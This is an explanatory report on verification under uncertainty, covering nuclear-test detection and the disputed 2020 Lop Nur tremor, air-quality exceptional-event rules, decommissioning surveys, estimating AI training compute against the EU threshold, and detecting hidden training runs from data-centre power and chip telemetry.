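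The proportions of the different forms of xenon help analysts tell the sources apart. A power reactor irradiates its fuel for months, so the longer-lived forms accumulate, whereas the short-lived forms are prominent in a fresh explosion. Makers of medical isotopes irradiate their uranium for only about a week, so their mixture is much closer to that of an explosion. After some days in the air, the short-lived forms have decayed, and only one form may be left to measure. Analysts then have to calculate from weather records where the air came from and whether a known plant could account for the reading.

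For this reason the CTBTO has worked on the sources of the background as well as on its detectors. Several manufacturers have pledged to keep their emissions below 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day, about 1/2,000 of what the dirtiest plants released, and some share measurements from their chimneys. The manufacturers lose little by cooperating, because they have no nuclear tests to hide.

Radioactive xenon is more useful for confirming a nuclear test than for giving the first alert. In April 2013, stations in Japan and Russia detected it 55 days after North Korea's third test, and the proportions of its isotopes suggested fission more than 50 days earlier. North Korea's second test, in 2009, produced a clear seismic signal and was publicly announced, but no station detected xenon afterward, so the absence of xenon is weak evidence that no test took place.

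### The tremor of 22 June 2020

A dispute in 2026 involved all these difficulties. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting secret nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled them by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that the gas can expand before it strains the rock. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of breaking the commitments it made when it signed the 1996 treaty. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

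The public evidence for an alleged secret Chinese nuclear test is a magnitude 2.75 tremor that a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 720 kilometres away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Six days later he told the Conference on Disarmament that it was "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The second wording is closer to what the recording can support.

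*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, quotes a CTBTO statement of 6 February that its network had detected no event on the day of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. It added that it can identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more, that these events were far below that level, and that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from this data alone. The two statements are compatible, because the network detected a signal that was too weak for the CTBTO to say what had produced it. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the second statement took so long.

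NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. It found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But it warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, Liang reports. Older reference recordings are of limited help because they come from tests such as the one of June 1994, for which Mykkeltvit (1994) lists magnitudes of about 5.7 to 5.8. That test produced roughly a thousand times the ground motion of the 2020 tremor.

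The location is uncertain too. The two positions that the CTBTO gave are about 60 kilometres apart, and both are around 100 kilometres from where the US Geological Survey placed the 1994 test. SWP nevertheless puts the source beneath the test site and reads the double signal as an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. A cavity collapses where the explosion was, so the two signals should have come from the same place. Either SWP's reading is wrong or the positions are too rough to show that the source was beneath the site. The positions are quite possibly that rough, because in 1994, with a far stronger signal, one automatic estimate in Mykkeltveit's list was nearly 300 kilometres from the Geological Survey's position.

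Small tremors are common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals shaped like those of known earlier events. The search found 30 events in an area of roughly 750 by 780 kilometres around the site, and the official bulletin contained one of them. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, when about 11 would be expected if they were spread evenly through the day, and Kitov infers that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity. The disputed tremor falls in the same period. Analysts have not reviewed the 30 detections individually, so some may be spurious. But at ten a day there would be more than 3,600 a year, and a test that mistook 1 per cent of them for nuclear explosions would produce about 36 false accusations a year.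 Yeaw replies that the signal indicates a single firing. Mines usually set off many charges in rapid sequence, so a single firing would be evidence against an ordinary quarry blast, but the signal could still have come from an earthquake or one isolated chemical charge.

Estimating the yield raises the calibration problem again. The two formulas given earlier describe much larger explosions, but if they are extended down to magnitude 2.75, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tonnes of TNT and the Nevada formula 36 tonnes. Published estimates span a similar range. Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes, SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department, and Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR it was perhaps tens of tons.

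Muffling an explosion in an underground cavity widens the range of possible yields much further. The largest recorded reduction in the seismic signal is a factor of 70, in a salt dome. In a 2012 report, the US National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Liang notes that China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, whereas Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for muffling because it lies in a salt lake. Kitov gives a factor of only 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities. An explosion measured at 10 tons could therefore be anything from 10 tons, if unmuffled, to 700 tons, if muffled in ideal salt.

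SWP takes the charge more seriously than most outside analysts. It multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to account for muffling, and argues that the resulting yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because chemical blasts in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. The argument is circular because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and the recording gives no independent sign that it did. Without muffling, a chemical explosion of a few tons would be enough to produce the signal, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright points out in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

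Other public evidence has not settled whether there was a nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of test tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but the site is large and a test might leave nothing visible from above. Nobody has announced detecting xenon or other fission products. The United States may have intercepted messages or other secret intelligence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it had any. The public evidence makes a small explosion plausible but does not prove that it was nuclear.

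The treaty also sets its limit where it is hardest to verify. It allows no nuclear test explosion, however small, and the United States reads this as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction. Countries may still set off chemical explosives, and may even use them to compress plutonium, if no such reaction starts. A seismometer cannot distinguish a lawful experiment from a forbidden one of the same strength. The distinction matters militarily because even small nuclear explosions can be useful. The National Academies judged that those below 100 tons can help with safety tests and with developing simple low-yield weapons.

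Better evidence probably exists or could be collected. The seismologist Paul Richards told Science that China's own earthquake network surely recorded the tremor at closer range. An inspection team could look for a hidden cavity by measuring gravity or the electrical resistance of the ground. But the treaty permits inspections only once it is in force, and nine more countries, including China and the United States, must ratify it first. Even then, Osugi explains, the treaty leaves the judgement to its member states rather than the CTBTO.

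The United States has since tried to get its instruments closer. American officials have pressed China about suspected nuclear tests in confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), and have proposed seismic and radiation sensors, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of the same Wall Street Journal report. Yeaw says China refused in earlier talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada site. On 30 September 2026 the United States also set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn what signals its detectors pick up from a muffled explosion, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*. That would improve the reference recordings, although Nevada rock may again differ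 from rock elsewhere.

### Smoke, ozone and the worst days of the year

Air regulators limit pollution that is often chemically the same as what nature produces. US law sets standards for fine particles, which can reach deep into the lungs, and for ozone, which forms when sunlight acts on vapours and nitrogen oxides. Wildfires emit both the particles and the gases that form ozone. Some ozone also descends from the stratosphere, where it occurs naturally.

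Whether an area meets EPA's limits for ozone and fine particles depends on a few of its worst days each year. For ozone, EPA takes the fourth-highest daily value at a monitor in each of three years and averages them. The average may not exceed 70 parts per billion. Suppose the three values are 68, 69 and 76. The average is 71 and the area fails. If EPA lets the state exclude three smoky days from the third year, and the fourth-highest value among the remaining days is 70, the average falls to 69 and the area passes. For fine particles, the daily limit is 35 micrograms per cubic metre. Where a monitor measures every day, the average uses the eighth-highest value of each year, so eight days of smoke can set that year's value. An area that fails has to adopt a clean-up plan, and new factories there face stricter permit requirements.

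Congress told EPA in 2005 to let states exclude air-quality readings caused by "exceptional events", and EPA's present rule dates from 2016. To exclude a reading, the state must describe the event and how pollution from it, such as smoke, reached the monitor. It must show a clear causal relationship between the event and the reading, and compare the reading with several years of earlier ones from the same monitor. It must also show that nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented the event, and that the event was either natural or a human activity unlikely to recur at that place. The public gets 30 days to comment before the state submits its case to EPA.

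EPA asks for more proof when a reading stands out less from the background. Under its guidance on wildfires and ozone, a case is simplest when the reading is at least 5 to 10 parts per billion above anything the monitor records without fires, or comes at a time of year when ozone is normally low. For less obvious cases, the state divides the fire's daily emissions of ozone-forming gases, in tons, by its distance from the monitor in kilometres. A result of 100 or more supports the claim, so a fire 100 kilometres away would have to emit 10,000 tons a day. If the result is lower, the state must provide further evidence, such as satellite images, chemical traces of smoke, or a statistical model that predicts the day's ozone from the weather.

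Such a model is subject to the limits described in the previous section. Suppose it predicts 66 parts per billion for a day on which the monitor read 78, and its predictions usually miss by about 7. The critical level for an excess is then 1.645 × 7, or 11.5. The excess of 12 is barely significant, but the smoke's true contribution could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20.

Particle pollution is often easy to attribute. When smoke from Canada covered New York in June 2023, the average for the worst day was above 100 micrograms per cubic metre, in a city where most days are below 10, and satellite pictures showed the plume. Ozone is harder to attribute, partly because its sources interact. Vapours from a distant fire can react with nitrogen oxides from local traffic, so the resulting ozone has no single source. EPA's first rule, from 2007, required states to show that the limit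 would have held "but for" the event. The 2016 rule dropped that as a separate requirement, but states must still show a causal relationship between the event and the high reading.

EPA has agreed with most of the wildfire claims it has formally ruled on, but that doesn't show much about how demanding the rule is. EPA considers only claims that could change a regulatory decision, and its regional offices discuss a case with the state before the state submits it, so many weak claims never reach a ruling.

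Michigan argued that wildfire smoke had raised ozone at one Detroit monitor on two days in June 2022. EPA agreed, excluded those readings, and in May 2023 declared that the area met an ozone standard it would have failed with them included. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had argued that local pollution better explained the high readings, and it went to court. Nobody disputed the measurements. The main health objection to the rule allowing such exclusions is that leaving out a day's readings does nothing for the people who breathed the air.

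The rule covers events and gives no relief for a constant high background. In the mountains of the American West, natural and foreign sources alone often contribute 40 to 50 parts per billion of ozone in spring and summer, so local sources can add only 20 to 30 before exceeding the limit. The annual limit for particles, which EPA lowered from 12 to 9 micrograms in 2024, presents the same difficulty. Sixty days of thin smoke can raise the yearly average as much as six days of dense smoke, but a state will find the effect of the thin smoke far harder to prove.

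European law allows governments to subtract the natural part of a pollution reading instead of discarding the whole day. The usual method for Saharan dust relies on rural monitors far from traffic and industry. If a rural monitor normally reads about 15 micrograms per cubic metre and reads 45 on a dusty day, the authorities attribute 30 to the desert. If a city monitor reads 70 that day, the city is still responsible for the remaining 40, which is below the European daily limit of 50 for coarser particles. This works because the desert adds roughly the same amount of dust to town and country, and it would not work for ozone that forms from a mixture of smoke and city fumes.

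### Comparing a cleaned site with its neighbour

To release the land for any use, the owner of a closed nuclear plant in the United States has to show that the remaining radioactivity will expose people to no more than 0.25 millisieverts a year above the background. The average American receives about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources, so the limit is about 8 per cent of the natural dose. Soil everywhere contains uranium, thorium and their decay products, and much of it also contains traces of fallout from old weapons tests.

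The NRC, the EPA and the US departments of energy and defence publish MARSSIM, a joint manual for the survey. The owner first uses a model of how people would live on the land to convert the dose limit into a concentration in soil. Surveyors then take samples from the site and from a reference area, which should have similar soil and geology but no history of contamination. They add the permitted concentration to each reference reading and rank all the readings together. The site passes if its readings are mostly lower than the adjusted reference readings.

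This works without any assumption about how the readings scatter, as a small example shows. If surveyors take three samples from each place and the site is exactly at the limit, the adjusted reference readings and the site readings have the same distribution. The 20 ways the two groups can fall among the six ranks are then equally likely. All three site readings rank lowest in only one of them, so a site that passes only on that result has a 5 per cent chance of passing when it is exactly at the limit. Real surveys take more samples to give a clean site a good chance of passing, and they scan for small hot spots that an average would hide.

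Doubtful results count against the owner, as they do under guarded acceptance, so the owner has a reason to pay for more samples. Unlike test-ban monitors, regulators can accept this rule, because the soil stays in place and either party can sample it again. The parties can still dispute the choice of reference area. A clean site can fail if the rock beneath it naturally holds more uranium than the rock beneath the reference area, and a contaminated site can pass if its rock holds less.

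## How precisely can training compute be measured against a legal line?

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is an exact number, but developers can only estimate how much computation a model took to train. They can base the estimate on records of chip use or on the model's design.

### Counting from the chips and from the model

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the length of the run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the utilisation (U), which is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve:

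C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer runs 4,096 H100s for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use. At 40 per cent utilisation,

C = 4,096 × (5.18 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The parameter method needs only the number of weights, also called parameters (P), and the number of tokens in the training data (D). A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. This forward pass produces the model's prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations. Each token therefore costs about six operations per weight:

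C ≈ 6 × P × D

For a model with 100 billion weights and 14 trillion tokens, this also gives 8.4 × 10²⁴, or 16 per cent below the threshold.

The hardware method's weak point is utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation at 20 to 60 per cent for language models. A verifier who knew the chips and dates exactly, but not the utilisation, could estimate this run's compute at anywhere from 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵. At 50 per cent utilisation, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the threshold. The chips would then have processed 17.5 trillion tokens in the 60 days, so a reliable token count would show whether the model is over the threshold. But developers tend to guard the size of their training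 data more closely than their chip records.

The total also depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same chips, days and utilisation would give 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. When a chip mixes formats, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming it used the fastest one throughout, which may overstate the total.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the parameter method has to count only those. If the 100 billion weights in the example were the active part of a 400-billion-weight model, an outsider who used the larger number would get 3.4 × 10²⁵. The formula also leaves out extra operations that long documents require, though this error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed one.

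### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues report a comparison of the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a few probably differed by more than a factor of two. They also cite a 2022 analysis that found a maximum difference of about a factor of two.

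The two methods sometimes agree only because they rely on the same inputs. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. If they put that figure into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving the parameter estimate. The two figures then match even if the token count is wrong. Comparing them is a test only if the utilisation comes from a separate record, such as activity counters on the chips.

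Those counters may also include work that the law leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass this way adds a third to the operations. The Commission excludes this repeated work, so chip counters can show a higher total than an honest developer declares.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and compare their average with the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product) in the main text but the harmonic mean, which is lower, in the annex. For estimates of 7.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.42 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is just above the European threshold and the harmonic mean is about 5 per cent below it.

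The study would treat a gap between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance only if it were implausibly large, meaning more than tenfold. This rule would produce few false accusations, but it would also miss many violations. The European and American thresholds themselves differ by only a factor of ten, and a developer who understated chip-hours and tokens in the same proportion would produce no gap. The study concedes that comparing a developer's own figures cannot expose deliberate fraud.

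### The Commission's margin of 30 per cent

The European Commission (2025) sets the current accuracy standard in its guidelines. Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

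Under this standard, a developer who reports 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used up to 1.09 × 10²⁵. If a report falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The annex that sets the margin includes no guard band and does not specify who gets the benefit of the doubt in this range.

The number of models in this range could grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, which leaves 84 in between. If models are about as dense around the lower threshold as they are between the two thresholds on a logarithmic scale, roughly 20 would fall in the doubtful range.

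The 30 per cent margin also gives the verifier a much stricter test than the tenfold rule. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 can both be within 30 per cent of the truth. If they differ by more than 1.86 (1.3 divided by 0.7), at least one must be outside the margin. A gap that large is a good reason to ask for the underlying records, though it is not evidence of fraud.

The Commission appears to have left these rules unchanged. The National Law Review reports that the EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, and *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report from August, still follows the hardware formula in the 2025 annex. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose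 AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025.

### What counts as training

Even a perfect record of every operation would not settle which operations count toward the model's total. The Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, with a list of exceptions. The table applies the Commission's rules to the example model, which starts at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each row is a separate case.

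| What else the developer did | FLOP added | Total if counted | Do the guidelines count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training that makes up 20% of the whole | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Generated 10 trillion tokens with a model of the same size, trained on the best 2 trillion and kept the data private | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The same, but with public data | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | No |
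| Ran failed experiments half the size of the final run | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Had a teacher model three times as large score every training token | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.68 × 10²⁵ | Apparently, under the general rule |
| Trained that teacher on the same amount of data | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | No |

Training after the first stage used to add a negligible amount of compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, training after the first stage took about 20 per cent of the total. Developers do not report compute for later training consistently. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, leaves reinforcement learning out of its compute total and compares that total with public figures for other models that cover different stages.

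In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers or moves that it generates itself, and generating them can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, but they would let developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer that used 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model could then leave out 19 per cent and report 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is below 10²⁵.

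Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it if other models could use the same data. They argue that a company that makes its own data should not face a higher count than one that buys it. The Commission includes this compute unless the data is public, and it also includes the compute used to generate samples that the developer threw away. The Commission's rule is closer to the wording of the recital, but it allows a developer to lower a model's count by publishing the data, without changing the model.

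Generating synthetic training data can take more chip time than training on it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project to build an entirely synthetic training set, which used 10,804 chip-hours to generate text and 4,936 for training. The developers also made about 42,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare their tools. They could count the calls and the tokens returned, but not the operations, because the model ran on Google's chips and its size is secret.

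The same project shows why discarded experiments are awkward for a verifier. Only 6,145 of its 16,044 chip-hours went into producing the final dataset, and the developers describe the rest as exploratory. The Commission excludes experiments that fail, or that improve the model only through lessons people learn from them. This is sensible, because otherwise every model's total would include some of its company's past research. But chips do the same kind of work in an experiment as in the final run, so to decide what counts, a verifier would have to trace which saved weights and data ended up in the released model.

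Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026), a study of small language models, counts six operations per student weight for each token, plus two per teacher weight for the teacher's forward pass. This formula excludes the compute used to train the teacher, as does the Commission. A student can therefore gain abilities from a model far above the threshold while its own count stays below. Including the teacher's training would close this gap, but a company that distilled ten students from one teacher would then count that training ten times.

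Some developers build a larger model by combining several finished ones. The Commission adds up the compute of all the parts, so combining two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each gives a model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, which would put the same model well below the threshold. They admit that developers could use their method to hide computation but know of no evidence that any do.

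Under a separate rule for fine-tuning, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the example model, that is 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that added 2 × 10²⁴ would stay below this line, although the combined training would come to 1.04 × 10²⁵. Since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, very few modifications will reach a third. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have set a fixed line for fine-tuning the largest models, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

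A developer may also keep training the same model after release. If the example model received another 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training each month, it would reach the threshold after eight months, even though no single run was large. The Act requires developers to give notification within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that this duty should begin when the developer commits to a plan that would cross the threshold within a set period.

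### Checking a declaration against other records

A verifier who doubts a declaration can look for evidence that the developer did not produce for the regulator, such as electricity records. The Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy use of their models. If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the 60-day run uses about 8.3 million kilowatt-hours. A developer who declared only half the chips would have to explain an electricity bill twice as large as the declaration implies. The bill is less useful for estimating utilisation, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power.

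Cloud companies charge by the number of chips rented and the length of the rental, so their billing records give an upper limit on a customer's computation. At full speed in the 16-bit format, an H100 needs about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a customer billed for fewer hours cannot have crossed the threshold on those chips in that format. In the 8-bit format, the figure is 1.4 million hours. The example run took 5.9 million chip-hours, so billing records alone could not show that it stayed below the threshold.

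Cloud records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission would need help from other governments there. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance.

Test scores offer a rougher check. A model that scores surprisingly well for its declared compute may have used more than its developer admits, or it may have better training data. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used only about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training. A verifier who inferred compute from the higher score would have badly overestimated the compute. Unusual scores can help a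 regulator decide whose records to examine, but they are poor evidence that a particular model crossed a legal threshold.

### Hooker's objection

Measuring training compute precisely is worthwhile only if the total helps indicate risk. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that small models often outperform larger ones, and that the thresholds in law have no clear scientific basis, ignore data quality and leave important questions of measurement open.

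Erben and colleagues accept much of this but still regard compute as the best measure available before a model exists. They would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, review it regularly and use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They note that the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold because of its abilities. They also argue that the hardware method works for any model design and that agreed rules can deal with most of the complications in the parameter method.

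Their reply is convincing for a threshold used as a filter. If a regulator wants to find the largest training runs in the world, an error of 40 per cent hardly matters. The reply is less convincing when a legal duty depends on which side of the line a model falls, because the counting rules alone can decide that. The power to designate smaller models helps only if the regulator can find out what those models can do, which a count of operations does not measure.

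A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold may match models above it by using much more computation to answer each question, although a model cannot always make good use of the extra computation. Erben and colleagues do not count this computation unless it takes place during training, because it depends on the companies and people who use the model. Counting it could put the same model below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

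## Can training be told apart from ordinary data centre work?

Counting operations helps enforce a ban on training only if the verifier knows which operations were training. Training and inference consist mostly of the same arithmetic, but the chips perform it with different timing, so their power draw fluctuates differently. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that software could recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy if the operator cooperated. It found no published figures on how often power-based methods raise false alarms, but three studies have since published some.

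### The rhythm of training

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that work in sync. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange their results so that all begin the next step with the same weights. They draw nearly full power while calculating but mostly wait during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports readings from a large training job. A chip's power can fall from close to its rated maximum to close to idle and rise again, and most of the recorded variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second.

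During inference, a chip draws a lot of power while it reads a user's prompt, less while it generates the answer, and little when it has no requests. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reproduces the power use of inference from rapid switches between these three states. Different servers switch at different moments, so their variations partly cancel. If 1,000 servers each vary by one kilowatt independently, their total varies by √1,000, or about 32 kilowatts. If they all rise and fall together, as in a training run, the total varies by 1,000 kilowatts. This gap widens as the number of servers grows, so larger training runs stand out more.

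In May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause oscillations in it, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

### Finding the beat with a meter on the building

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a verifier could find this rhythm with a single power meter on a whole facility. They had no access to real facility data, so they simulated it. In the compliant case, the facility mostly runs inference. In the other case, one large training run replaces the inference. Both cases also include eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, which together account for a tenth of the peak power.

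The rhythm is harder to detect because it drifts. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link slows the whole run. A standard test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of the training runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

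The method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The contrast at a frequency is the natural logarithm of the variation there divided by the frame's median. The computer then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

V = (sum of the contrasts along the path − total steps between neighbouring frequencies) / 36

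There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but a standard algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. A path loses a point for every step it jumps in frequency. Training produces high contrast at frequencies that change only gradually, so a path can follow them and lose few points. The high values from inference are scattered across frequencies, so a path has to make larger jumps to collect them. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

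With the alarm level set to flag 1 per cent of compliant five-minute windows, the method detected at least 96 per cent of windows with training, and all of them when the drift was moderate. An idealised test given the exact statistics of both cases detected every window with training, so better analysis could add little.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second mixes the high and low parts of a typical cycle, and detection falls to 32 per cent. If the meter removes fast variation before sampling, it needs about 3.4 readings a second. Utilities track their customers' demand in 5- to 15-minute intervals, which are far too long. But a suitable meter is modest equipment, and the verifier can clamp it to a supply cable without relying on the operator's hardware.

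The main weakness of the result is that it comes from a simulation. The training half uses a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), with parameters taken from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half and have not compared it with real recordings, though they deliberately made its fluctuations large. The simulation may understate the signal, because in it power drops by only about 30 per cent during each exchange, whereas *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second.

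The timing of these drops is a bigger worry. *EasyRider* reports that they occur every few seconds, and Choukse and colleagues report that they can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. The simulated detector searched only for cycles shorter than about 3.3 seconds, so it could miss some very large runs that nobody had tried to hide. A verifier can search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies keep the power readings of real facilities secret, as *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) notes.

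### Readings from the chips themselves

Real measurements exist for smaller systems. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from the counters built into Nvidia chips, which track activity including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

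They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on statistics from 30-second windows. It was 98.2 per cent accurate, detecting 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the other work. It also worked well on new hardware. When they left one chip model out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on that model, accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent on ordinary, undisguised work.

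The classifier relies on how the readings change over time, because a single average is not enough. When Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 configurations of non-training work with training, about 35 per cent fell within training's range of operations per byte of memory traffic. Measuring only energy is not enough either, because the verifier does not know how many tokens the chips processed, and serving three tokens takes about as much computation as training on one. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will always reveal training, but their argument relies on this threefold difference per token, so the verifier would also need a token count.

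Rahman and Tajdari's largest system had eight chips, and they did not test a service with many simultaneous users, which is the main ordinary workload in a commercial data centre. The method also depends on genuine counter readings. Software under the operator's control normally reads the counters, and it could report invented values or replay old ones. They therefore call for chips that protect and sign their own readings.

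A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He gave his main detector only recordings of the permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle), with no examples of training, and had it flag anything different. It raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows.

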